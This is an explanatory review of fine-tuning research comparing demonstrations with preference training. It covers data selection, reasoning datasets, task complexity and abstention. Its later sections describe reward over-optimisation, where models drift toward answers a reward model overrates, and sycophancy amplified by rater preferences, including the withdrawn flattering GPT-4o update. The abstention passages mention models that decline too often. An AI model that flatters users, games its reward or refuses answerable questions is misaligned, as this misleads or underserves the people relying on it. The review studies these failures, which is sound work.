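Dohmatob and colleagues prove a result for the case where data is abundant, the pruner is nearly perfect and the developer has already decided what fraction to keep. Keeping the hard examples gives the lowest error if the generator is also nearly perfect, while keeping the easy ones does if the generator is poor. Intuitively, hard examples locate the decision boundary most precisely because they lie near it, but they are also the ones a poor generator mislabels. Easy examples lie farther from the boundary, so they are safer to keep when the labels are bad.

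In simulations, the team varied the amount of data and the quality of the generator. Keeping all the data worked best when data was scarce or the generator was poor. A small set of hard examples worked better only when data was plentiful and the labels were good. The team found a similar switch in image recognition, where one model labelled the training pictures for the next. Keeping easy examples worked better when the labelling model had learned from 160,000 pictures, and keeping hard ones worked better when it had learned from 1.2 million.

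The theory fits the selection experiments loosely. It explains why a single rule such as "keep the hardest examples" can work on one data pool and fail on another. But it covers only one task with two possible labels, while an assistant has to handle thousands of tasks. Discarding examples from an assistant's training data can remove a whole skill, a risk the theory doesn't cover.

### Style levels off before reasoning does

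Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, asked how performance grows with data on tasks that have right answers. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on between 100 and 10,000 demonstrations, or as many as each dataset held. The tasks were school mathematics, questions that need two facts chained together, programming, and instructions with explicit constraints. Accuracy $P$ followed a power law in the number of demonstrations $D$:

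$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

For Llama 3 8B on mathematics, the fitted values were $a = 19.47$ and $b = 7.66$. The curve gives accuracy of about 36% at 100 examples, 48% at 1,000 and 62% at the full 7,500. Each tenfold increase in examples multiplies accuracy by $10^{1/b}$, or 1.35. This growth cannot continue indefinitely, since the curve would reach 100% at about 280,000 examples, but accuracy showed no sign of levelling off at 1,000.

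The table converts the published values of $b$ into the relative gain in accuracy from ten times as much data.

| Task (training data) | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 35% | 59% | 52% |
| Two-step questions (SubQA) | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Programming (StarCoder) | 10% | 14% | 38% |
| Constrained instructions (Conifer) | 21% | 28% | 26% |
| Constrained instructions (Dolly) | 12% | 16% | 17% |

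The last two rows compare quality and quantity most directly. Both sets of models were scored on the same test, but Conifer's prompts, unlike most of Dolly's, contain the kinds of constraint that the test checks. For all three base models, ten times as much Conifer data raised the score by a markedly larger proportion than extra Dolly data did. In this case, extra data helped more when the data was better, the opposite of what one would expect if quality simply replaced quantity.

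To separate style from reasoning, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the models' wrong answers by type of mistake. Each training example broke a problem into smaller questions, answered them in turn, and gave the final answer in a fixed form. Models had largely learned this layout after 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling as examples were added, up to the full dataset. They also report that the total number of mistakes correlates more closely with reasoning mistakes than with formatting mistakes. This adds little evidence, because each correlation appears to be based on about four versions of a model, and the two correlations are close in mathematics ($r^2$ of 0.98 for reasoning and 0.93 for formatting).

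Another of their comparisons shows why LIMA's evaluation could have missed this growth. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's thousand examples and another on a thousand mathematics problems. The mathematics model solved 46.5% of the test problems and the LIMA model 14.7%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using a prompt from the LIMA study, it preferred the LIMA model's 84% of the time and the mathematics model's less than 1%. The judge did prefer the more accurate model on two-step questions, so such judgements aren't always this wrong. But a developer who used that judge to label preference pairs for the mathematics problems would have rewarded a conversational tone over correct answers, so preference training can have the same problem.

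In experiments by Xia and colleagues on large pools, which were designed to answer a different question, more data also helped when it taught a skill that the base model was still weak at. Llama 3 8B solved between 54% and 60% of school mathematics problems after training on 10,000 random examples from OpenHermes, which includes a good deal of mathematics, and 73% after training on all one million. After training on all of WildChat, which is mostly ordinary conversation, the same model solved 57%, no better than after training on 10,000 random WildChat examples. Qwen2 7B, which already solved 72% before any fine-tuning, did slightly worse with all of OpenHermes than with a small sample.

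More data also improved the ability to follow explicit constraints. In all four combinations of model and pool, training on the full dataset beat training on any of the random draws in a test of following instructions such as a required length or format. A model may learn a house style from a hundred examples, but doing exactly what a user asks is harder, and it's a large part of an assistant's usefulness to most users.

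### Small reasoning sets and large ones

In early 2025, LIMO ("Less Is More for Reasoning") and s1 seemed to show that even advanced reasoning needs little data. Both projects fine-tuned strong models on small sets of difficult problems with long worked solutions. Open projects such as OpenThoughts, whose models are called OpenThinker, instead collected as many solutions as they could.

Dohmatob and colleagues gathered results from three earlier papers for models built on Qwen2.5 32B. The tests use problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students. The right-hand column covers only the problems that *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (Sun and colleagues, 2025) classed as hard.

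| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024, all problems | AIME, hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.5% | 1.0% |
| s1, selected | 1,000 | 56.7% | |
| s1, whole pool | 59,000 | 53.3% | |
| OpenR1-Math sample | 1,000 | | 28.4% |
| Larger samples | 2,000 | | 35.4% |
| | 10,000 | | 52.1% |
| OpenThinker | 114,000 | 50.2% | 47.9% |
| OpenThinker2 | 1,000,000 | | 64.9% |

The case for "less is more" looks weaker when the scores are given as problems solved instead of percentages. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so 56.7% is 17 correct and 53.3% is 16. The model trained on the 1,000 selected examples beat the one trained on the full pool of 59,000 by one problem. It is fair to conclude that the other 58,000 examples added nothing measurable to the average, which is remarkable, but not that they did harm.

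On the hard problems, accuracy was more than twice as high with a million examples as with 1,000. The rise isn't smooth, since 10,000 examples beat OpenThinker's 114,000, and the datasets differ in more than size. Still, 1,000 examples produced less than half of the available improvement.

Dohmatob and colleagues explain the contrast with their theory, treating the base model as the generator. It is strong on typical problems, where a few hard examples should be enough, and weak on the hardest, where more data should help. This explanation is suggestive, but it was made after the results were known, and the base model's role in the experiments differs somewhat from the generator's in the theory. The generator supplies the training labels, whereas in LIMO and s1 a much stronger reasoning model wrote the solutions and the base model learned from them.

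DeepSeek-R1, a typical source of the solutions in small reasoning datasets, learned to reason through reinforcement learning. A thousand of its solutions can pass much of that skill to another model, whose developer can then skip the reinforcement learning stage, but someone had to run that stage first. These datasets show that demonstrations can transfer the results of reinforcement learning, but they don't show that curated demonstrations could have produced those results without it.

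These figures date from early 2025, and the contest problems of that period no longer challenge the strongest models. Later practice has favoured large sets. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set, for example, resembles OpenThoughts more than s1.

### Does fine-tuning add ability or bring it out?

The growth in reasoning scores could mean that fine-tuning teaches the model something new or that it makes an existing ability more reliable. The superficial alignment hypothesis requires the second explanation to be true.

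In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin and colleagues compared the individual word choices of base and fine-tuned models. As Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, a fine-tuned model first answers a question. At each position in the answer, the base model is then given the question and the answer so far. The two models agree if the base model's most probable next token is the one in the fine-tuned model's answer. Lin and colleagues found agreement at most positions. The differences were mainly in words that set the tone or organise the text, and they became rarer as the answer went on. The same team also got base models to follow instructions with a well-designed prompt and no training.

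The method makes the base model's task much easier, because at each tested position the model is given a competent answer up to that point. A model that can predict the next token from there might not have been able to produce the answer on its own. Counting tokens also treats every position as equally important, but a refusal and a harmful answer may diverge at the first word, after which the base model would predict the rest of either one well.

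Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on a model that writes out long reasoning. They took answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions and compared them with the choices of 1.5-billion-parameter models. Disagreement with ordinary small models fell to about 20% early in the answer, then climbed back to around 30% and stayed there. Disagreement with a small model that had also learned to reason was low throughout, so the difference in size can't be the main reason for the higher rate. The team concluded that reasoning is less superficial than following instructions.

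The disagreements clustered at the start of sentences, on words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". These words steer what comes next, even though they look like matters of style. For example, "wait" leads the model to check its last step. The team used this to build a hybrid in which the large model began some of the sentences and a small one usually finished them. The hybrid kept between 86% and 100% of the large model's performance on four sets of problems, while cutting the estimated computation by 30% to 50%. Changing a few tokens can therefore have a large effect on the answer.

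Raghavendra and colleagues ran a more direct test with 100 news events that could not have been in Llama 3 8B's pretraining data. They taught the facts to two versions of the model, then asked questions that combined each event with another fact, such as the name of a singer's father. The base model got 37% right, while a version first fine-tuned on two-step questions about older material got 55%. When they supplied the relevant event in the prompt instead, the scores were 34% and 71%. Earlier fine-tuning had evidently improved the model's use of facts introduced later. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the base model already had this skill in latent form, and the question can't be settled without a definition of "ability".

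### Measuring superficiality by program length

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition based on how much information one would have to add to a pretrained model to make it good at a task, with information measured by the length of a computer program.

A task $T$ consists of a set of possible inputs, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring answers. For school mathematics, the inputs are word problems and the rule gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at a target score $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches it:

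$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P\,\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \geq \delta\}$$

A program that solved 90% of word problems from scratch would have to be very long, since it would need to contain the rules of English as well as arithmetic. Now let the program use the parameters $\theta$ of a pretrained model free of charge:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\,\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

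Here $P_\theta$ is the program with access to the model. The drop from $C(T_\delta)$ to $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is the information the model holds about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that, for many complex tasks of practical interest, a short program with access to a pretrained model can reach a high score.

No procedure can find the shortest program in general, but researchers can write a program that works and measure its length, which proves that the shortest one is no longer than that. Some of the team's programs contain a prompt that they put before every question, some contain a few training examples and fine-tune the model on them before answering, and others contain a small set of additional parameters to attach to the model. The length includes the script and any data or parameters it contains, but not standard software libraries.

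The programs use the model itself to compress the examples they store. A token takes one bit to store if the model assigns it a probability of 50%, and ten bits if the probability is 1 in 1,024. This is the SFT loss measured in bits, so a demonstration takes few bits to store when the model already assigns it a high probability.

Without adaptation, the three pretrained models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a short paragraph of plain text, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3's score to 72.2%. A program of 1.2 million bits, or 151 kilobytes, raised it to 78.4%, whereas pretraining used terabytes of text. On a test of instruction following, all three models reached their best scores with programs slightly larger than 1.25 megabytes.

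These results remove much of the apparent conflict with Raghavendra and colleagues. The first 545 bytes produced most of Olmo 3's improvement, the next 150 kilobytes added only six points, and much longer programs brought no substantial further gain. The original hypothesis did not specify a target score. Adaptation takes very little information to reach a decent score, but it may take a great deal more to reach the highest score possible.

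The team then compared pretrained models with their finished versions, which had been through all the post-training that turns a base model into an assistant. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on school mathematics and 25 million bits for its best score on following instructions. For the finished model, going beyond about 10,000 bits made hardly any difference. The contrast was sharper for the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3. Its pretrained version needed a program of around 50 billion bits, roughly enough to store a complete new copy of the model, to reach its best mathematics score of 58.4%. The finished version reached 82.8% with only a short program.

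Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this to mean that post-training makes existing abilities easy to reach. They acknowledge that part of the effect has a simpler cause. The post-training mix included the training data for both tests, so the finished models had already been trained on those tasks. The team ran two further tasks to separate the explanations. Their measurements are also only upper bounds, so the gap could still shrink if someone finds a short program that raises the pretrained SmolLM3's score much higher. SmolLM3's final score was 24 points above anything the team got from its pretrained version, so on the evidence so far, post-training did more than make an already reachable score easier to reach.

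Program length also leaves out the work of finding the program. The team searched through many settings and drew on a large collection of mathematics problems to arrive at their 545 bytes. Similarly, the size of a curated dataset, which may be tiny, doesn't reflect the judgement that went into choosing it.

### Which stage should do the selecting?

Even if the hypothesis is right, preference data might do the selecting just as well as demonstrations do. Task complexity could be used to compare the two, because its definition puts no limit on what a program may contain. Recording which of two answers is better takes one bit. A program could have the model generate pairs of answers from a fixed random seed, look up a stored judgement for each pair, and train the model with DPO. At 4,358 bits, it would have room for about 4,000 judgements, minus the space taken up by the script. Vergara-Browne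 and colleagues did not build programs of this kind, so their work doesn't show whether judgements or demonstrations can reach a given score in fewer bits. Their comparison of pretrained and finished models doesn't answer this either, because they measured the combined effect of all the training stages after pretraining.

If anything, the hypothesis favors the later stages, since preference training and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards both work best when the model already has the ability but uses it unreliably. At a 29.6% success rate, the highest among the three pretrained models, eight independent attempts at a typical problem would include a right answer about 94% of the time, so training with a checkable reward would usually have a right answer to reinforce. At a 2.6% success rate, that chance drops to 19%, and a few demonstrations beforehand would prevent many failed attempts.

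## What can preference training teach that demonstrations cannot?

There are four main reasons to expect preference training to add something to demonstrations. Its data includes bad answers as well as good ones, and the bad answers can be the model's own. Judging an answer is also often easier than writing one, and training on scores can teach a model to decline questions it would probably get wrong. There are serious objections to each reason, and some of these advantages do not depend on preference data.

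### Learning from the worse answer

Demonstrations show a model what to write but not what to avoid. SFT makes other answers less probable, since probabilities add up to one, but it does so regardless of their quality. A good paraphrase of the demonstrated answer can lose probability along with a factually wrong answer. In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, an essay on why assistants should need RLHF, Goldberg (2023) found this objection to SFT intuitive but unconvincing, because SFT works well in practice.

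The gradient of the DPO loss shows how preference training treats the two answers differently. In the notation used earlier for the loss, Rafailov and colleagues derive

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(s_\theta(y_l)-s_\theta(y_w)\big)\Big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big)\Big]$$

Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so the term with $y_w$ raises the preferred answer's probability and the term with $y_l$ lowers the rejected answer's. The SFT gradient has only a term that raises the demonstrated answer's probability. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ scales the step. It is 0.5 at the start of training, when the model equals its reference and both implied rewards are zero. It falls to 0.12 when the preferred answer's implied reward is higher by two, and rises to 0.88 when the rejected answer's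 is higher by two. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this factor could cause the model to degenerate.

Training on preference pairs doesn't guarantee that the preferred answer becomes more probable, because the loss depends only on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. If training halves the preferred answer's probability and cuts the rejected answer's to a tenth, the loss falls even though the model is now less likely to give either answer. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, saw both probabilities fall when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs from two much stronger models, and the model got worse. They suspect that even the rejected answers were better than the model's own, so training suppressed good behaviour.

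Goldberg gives a theoretical reason for negative feedback. A careless or hostile teacher who picks all the demonstrations can mislead a learner by withholding the examples that would expose a wrong rule. The teacher cannot do this if the learner can try out answers and ask whether they are right, provided the replies are truthful. But a learner can't ask anything when the preference pairs are fixed, so the argument supports feedback on the model's own answers more than preference pairs in general.

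Having a rejected answer is not enough either, as a result about SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) shows. SPIN needs no judges. It treats each demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's own attempt at the same prompt as the rejected one. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that a simplified SPIN, without the logistic function, makes the same update as SFT on average. The only addition is a push against the model's own answers, and its average is

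$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

Lowering the probability of everything a model writes, in proportion to how often the model writes it, changes nothing. The logistic function makes this no longer exactly true, but curators can still take an encouraging lesson from it, which is that a person or a test has to separate the model's bad answers from its good ones before negative examples can help much.

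### Two weak answers and a stronger model

Geng and colleagues provide the best evidence that rejected answers carry information of their own. They hypothesize that a model can improve by training on pairs in which the preferred answer is no better than the model's own answers, as long as the rejected answer is worse. They call the gap in quality between the two answers the "delta."

The first experiment counted the bold section headings in each answer. Llama 3.2 3B initially wrote an average of 5.9. After SFT on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4, as one would expect from imitation. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it wrote 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Reversing the pairs reduced the average to 1.1, while pairs with equal numbers of headings left it at 6.1. The model had learned from the pairs whether to write more or fewer headings, and when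 three were preferred to two, it wrote far more than either example contained.

Geng and colleagues then tried the idea on Tülu 3, an open assistant. Its developers had built preference pairs from strong models' answers, with GPT-4o as the judge, which cost around $10,000. Geng's team kept the prompts and the starting SFT model but took every preferred answer from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with no judge. The scores are averages over 11 tests.

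| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, source of the rejected answers | 45.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, source of the preferred answers | 57.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 57.2 |
| The same, after DPO on the original pairs | 63.0 |
| The same, after DPO on the weak pairs | 63.4 |

The preferred answers were stronger on some subjects than the averages indicate. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on a test of competition mathematics, about twice the Tülu model's 31.2, so the Tülu model could have improved there partly by simply learning from a better model. School mathematics is a cleaner case. An even weaker pair of models solved 66% and 39% of the problems, and training on their answers raised the Tülu model from 76% to about 80%.

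The gap in quality between the two answers mattered more than the quality of the better one. Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, results improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Once the preferred answers were as good as the trained model's own, improving them made little difference. SFT on the preferred answers helped only when they came from a stronger model, and even SFT on answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen improved results less than DPO with preferred answers from the 3-billion-parameter one. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison puts SFT at some disadvantage, since the Tülu model had already been through SFT on strong demonstrations.

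They also prove a version of the result in a toy setting much like the one Dohmatob and colleagues used for pruning, where a model classifies points by which side of a flat boundary they lie on. Let $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles between the true boundary and those of a better and a worse teacher. The difference between the teachers' directions has an overlap of $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$ with the true direction, which is positive however poor both teachers are. With cosines of 0.3 and 0.1, the teachers are right about 60% and 53% of the time, yet they can usually improve a student that is right 80% of the time, because in many dimensions their errors seldom line up with the student's. The student improves only for a limited amount of training, after which it starts to absorb the teachers' errors.

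When nobody can yet demonstrate a task well, curation has no good answers to select. Developers may still know which of two poor answers is better, and preference training can use that comparison. For school mathematics or everyday advice, a developer with excellent demonstrations could reasonably see no need to learn from weak answers.

### Correcting the model's own mistakes

During SFT, the model predicts each token from well-written text by someone else, but in use it continues its own text. If it makes an error on 1% of tokens, about 63% of its 100-token answers will contain at least one error, and the demonstrations may not show how to continue after one. On-policy training uses the model's own answers, so it can address errors that well-written demonstrations don't contain. For example, the K2 Team's small models produced repetitive loops, which appear as soon as a developer samples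 from such a model.

Preference training isn't always on-policy. Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as starting from pairs sampled from the SFT model, but they expected developers to reuse public datasets. Olmo 3's pairs came from two Qwen models. If the model that generated the pairs is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend SFT on the preferred answers first, so that the reference model at least resembles it.

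Swamy and colleagues doubt the usual explanation of why on-policy data helps. In robotics, a learner that sees its own mistakes can learn to recover from them. A language model can't delete a token it has written, so it is unclear whether it can learn anything similar. This objection is weaker for models that reason at length, because they can write "wait" and check the previous step.

Their other doubt is whether sampling new answers adds information. In standard RLHF, the reward model that grades these answers was trained on the original preference data, so sampling more of them can't reveal anything further about what people prefer. When the team nearly tripled the number of prompts used to train a model this way, the results hardly changed. The objection doesn't apply if people judge the new answers or a program tests them, because each judgement or test adds information.

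Curators can also use the model's mistakes in SFT by having people rewrite its bad answers. Sencar and colleagues did something similar when their experts worked from unacceptable model answers. The corrected answers are demonstrations chosen to address the model's actual faults. But they go out of date as the model changes, whereas on-policy training keeps drawing new samples from the current model.

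### Judging is often easier than writing

Offline preference training, such as DPO on a fixed set of pairs, adjusts the language model directly. Online training fits a reward model to the same pairs and then uses it to grade new answers. Online training usually gives better results, even though the extra step can only lose information. Swamy and colleagues propose that this is because judging is easier to learn than writing. Most people can recognise a good summary more easily than they can write one. If that holds for language models too, a reward model could learn to judge from less data than a language model needs to learn to write.

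Under ideal conditions, fitting a reward model and then finding the best language model for it gives the same result as fitting the language model directly. Any language model implies a reward for an answer, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The two routes give the same result if the available reward models can express exactly the rewards that the available language models imply, and if every optimisation finds the true best solution. Swamy and colleagues prove this for the case without a reference model. They also prove the corresponding result for DPO and RLHF, on the further assumption that the ideal solution is among the available language models.

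Their experiments on summarising Reddit posts didn't match the theory. They used the same starting model, data, loss and settings for online and offline training. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries for each post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new training pair. Online training's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, stayed 10 to 12 percentage points higher as the team varied the amount of preference data.

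The team's explanation is that a simple judge is enough to fit the preference data, and training against that judge limits the search to language models that are best for some simple judge. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the language model picked out good summaries almost as well as one of the same size.

They also predicted that the online advantage would disappear when judging was as hard as writing. To test this, they first asked for two-word summaries, which take hardly any planning. In a second test, they rewarded word overlap with a particular human summary, so a perfect judge would have to know that summary and could simply write it out. Online training gained at most about one point on the two-word summaries and nothing on the overlap task.

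These predictions could easily have failed, so their success is better evidence than an explanation devised afterwards. But the experiments cover only summarisation with one family of models, and they compare two ways of using preference data without testing either against demonstrations. Swamy and colleagues expect similar reasoning to apply to SFT. Their explanation also implies that direct training should catch up if given unlimited data, so the advantage is one of efficiency.

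Curators can also take advantage of how easy it is to judge answers, by having a model write many and keeping the best as demonstrations. But a judge can't reward an answer the model never gives. When Raghavendra and colleagues applied DPO directly to base models, the models often answered mathematics problems with a word or phrase, and the penalty for drifting from the base model discouraged the step-by-step style the team wanted. Weakening the penalty helped slightly, but training on a modest number of demonstrations first helped much more.

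### Knowing when not to answer

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that demonstrations can teach a model to make things up. As The Decoder reported, he gave the example of a demonstration that pairs a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer "Solo". If the model learned this fact in pretraining, the demonstration teaches it to answer from what it knows, but otherwise it teaches the model to answer confidently without knowing. Checking demonstrations for accuracy doesn't solve the problem, because the answer is true in both cases.

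Goldberg developed the argument in writing and limited it to questions that the model must answer from its own knowledge, which excludes creative writing and summaries of a supplied text. Demonstrations can teach a model to say "I don't know", but they don't easily teach it when to say so, because the writer can't see which facts the model has learned. The same is true when another model writes the demonstrations. The student model learns to answer questions whose answers only the teacher model knows, and perhaps to decline questions it could have answered.

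A score can teach the missing rule. Suppose a right answer earns +1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −2. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering earns on average

$$p-2(1-p)=3p-2$$

which is better than abstaining only if $p$ exceeds 2/3.

| Chance of being right | Average score for answering | Best choice | What an ordinary correct demonstration teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
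| 90% | +0.7 | Answer | Answer |
| 70% | +0.1 | Answer | Answer |
| 40% | −0.8 | Abstain | Answer |

Under reinforcement learning, the model tries many questions and receives these scores. Schulman thought language models have an internal sign of how sure they are about simple questions. If the model has this sign, training can link it to the decision to abstain. The developer doesn't need to find out which facts the model knows.

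In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) generalise the rule. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of $t/(1-t)$, answering is worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$. They also show why cleaner pretraining data wouldn't remove the need for such a penalty. A model that fits even error-free text well will still make some mistakes about facts that follow no pattern. For instance, if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

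The choice of score is critical. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a mistake or an "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the score. According to *KARL* (2026), training on right-or-wrong rewards improved accuracy but eliminated abstention. *TruthRL* (2025) similarly reports that ordinary SFT and ordinary reinforcement learning both made Llama 3.1 8B slightly more accurate on CRAG benchmark questions but much more prone to hallucination. Rewarding truthfulness instead cut hallucination from 43.5% to 19.4% in the paper's headline result.

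Demonstrations can teach a model when to abstain, but only if they are written for that particular model. Curators would need to probe the model before writing the data. They could ask it each question ten times, write the correct answer as the demonstration if it was right at least seven times, and write "I don't know" otherwise. SFT on that dataset would teach roughly the 2/3 rule. Researchers already use versions of this method. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) sorts questions into known and unknown according to whether the initial model answers them correctly, and *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) surveys several projects that built SFT or DPO data in a similar way.

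They may not stay accurate for long, because training changes what the model can answer. *REIN* (2026) therefore estimates the boundary from fresh samples during training, and counts a question as answerable if at least one sample is right. This rule is lenient, since a model with a 20% chance of success would pass it 83% of the time with eight samples, although under the scores above it should abstain. *Purging the Gray Zone* also warns that training on such data can leave a model abstaining too often or too rarely. Probing also requires the curator to sample from the model and check the results, which is much of the work done in the later stage.

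The argument for abstention training also supports preference data only in part. Raters who always prefer a right answer to "I don't know", and "I don't know" to a wrong answer, rank the three responses without setting how confident a model should be before it answers. The 2/3 threshold comes from the sizes of the rewards. Schulman raised the related problem that a reward model fitted to rankings gives little indication of how much better one answer is than another. Goldberg counted any training with an external score as reinforcement learning, and the studies that support his argument mostly check answers against known facts. A developer could accept the whole argument and still use checkable rewards instead of preference training.

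Those methods need care as well. A model may never say "I don't know" on its own, which leaves nothing to reward, so Goldberg suggested first using a little SFT to introduce the phrase. *KARL* reports that abstention can collapse under fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1, so it lets the model explore what it can answer before training it to abstain. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives full reward for either a right answer or an expression of uncertainty. A model could get a perfect score by declining every question, but in the experiment it mainly declined those it would have got wrong. The paper attributes this to training that favours small changes in behaviour.

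Any fixed set of scores also builds in one attitude to risk, but someone checking a drug dose wants a higher confidence threshold than someone playing a quiz. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains models to follow a threshold stated in the prompt, which an earlier method had failed to do.

The early evidence on Schulman's claim was mixed. One commenter on Goldberg's essay pointed out that OpenAI's own InstructGPT results showed more hallucination after RLHF than after SFT alone. Another replied that the difference was small and held only for the largest model. Those results came from tasks such as summarising, where the answer should come from a supplied text, so they don't directly test Schulman's claim, which concerns questions the model answers from memory. Other commenters objected that fine-tuning all of a model's parameters might teach it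 the new fact. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new facts reduced hallucination at first and increased it later, which partly supports both sides.

### Methods between SFT and RLHF

Several methods keep some of these advantages without a full RLHF stage, which makes "skipping preference training" less precise than it sounds.

In **rejection sampling**, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge or a test picks the best, and the model trains on it with the ordinary SFT loss. The data is on-policy, and the method takes advantage of the fact that judging an answer is often easier than writing one. But training doesn't use the rejected answers, and the method can't help with prompts where every attempt is bad.

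**ORPO**, or odds ratio preference optimisation, combines SFT and preference training in a single stage. It adds a term to the SFT loss that raises the odds of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and it needs no reference model. Developers still have to collect preference pairs.

In **on-policy distillation**, a student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model assigns its own probability to each token the student chose. The student then trains to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. This corrects mistakes the student actually makes and shows where in the answer they occur, whereas a preference judgement applies only to the whole answer. But the student may copy the teacher's confidence without having the knowledge that justifies it, and the teacher was often trained with preference training or reinforcement learning itself.

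| Method | Who writes the answers | Source of the signal | Lowers specific bad answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | People or other models | The demonstration | No |
| Rejection sampling | The model being trained | A judge or test | No |
| SPIN | The model, paired with demonstrations | The demonstration | Only by assuming the model's answer is worse |
| ORPO | Any source | Preference pairs | Yes |
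| On-policy distillation | The model being trained | A teacher's probabilities | Yes, token by token |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | Any source | Preference pairs | Yes |
| RLHF | The model being trained | A reward model | Yes |

### Over-optimised rewards and flattery

The failures of preference training are a large part of the appeal of doing without it. A reward model is an imperfect summary of a limited number of judgements, and training pushes the model towards answers that the reward model scores highly, including any that it scores too highly. Suppose one in a thousand of a model's answers is padded nonsense that the reward model rates above everything else. Choosing the highest-scoring of four answers selects the nonsense about 0.4% of the time, but choosing from a thousand selects it 63% of the time. Researchers call it over-optimisation when the reward model's score keeps rising while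 the answers become worse, as people would judge them.

DPO can push a preferred trait too far even though it uses no separate reward model. The training pairs ranked three headings above two, but none showed that 81 was too many. A penalty for drifting from the reference model limits this problem, but it also limits useful changes.

Swamy and colleagues point out that a reward function can't represent some disagreements among raters. If a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A reward function gives each answer a single score, and no three scores can reproduce this cycle.

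Flattery comes from a more ordinary weakness in the judgements. Schulman observed that RLHF relies on human approval, "what's convincing, what sounds right", and that raters often lack the information to check a claim. A long answer may also be mostly right but contain one serious error, such as one faulty line in a hundred lines of code. Raters can therefore prefer an answer that agrees with the user to a more accurate one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of its release because it was excessively flattering. The company thought that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

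SFT tends to reproduce a bias in its data, while preference training can magnify it. If 55% of the demonstrations flatter the user, a model that imitates them well will flatter about 55% of the time. If raters instead choose the flattering answer in 55% of otherwise equal pairs, the implied reward gap is 0.2. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a common setting, ideal preference training then multiplies the odds of flattery by about 7.4, so a model that started out flattering users half the time would end up doing it 88% of the time. A slight preference among raters for the more accurate answer would be magnified in the same way, and a developer who skips preference training loses that benefit too.

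## What happens when developers skip or shrink preference training?

A developer can measure what preference training adds by training a copy of a fine-tuned model on preference data and comparing the two. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT in 2022, and the copy performed clearly better. Later results vary by task. Preference training has kept an advantage over demonstrations alone on open-ended requests, but in mathematics, rewards for correct answers can produce much of the improvement, even when the demonstrations are poor. Developers who leave out preference training usually replace it with another form of feedback, so their results are weaker evidence about demonstrations alone than they seem.

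### Helpfulness in the first assistants

Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, on their contractors' demonstrations. They then trained this supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model with RLHF to make InstructGPT, using ranked answers to 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 customer prompts for the reinforcement learning. In 73.4% of comparisons (±2 points), raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to the SFT model's. The test prompts came from customers whose data the team had not used in training. A second group of raters, who had supplied no training data, had similar preferences.

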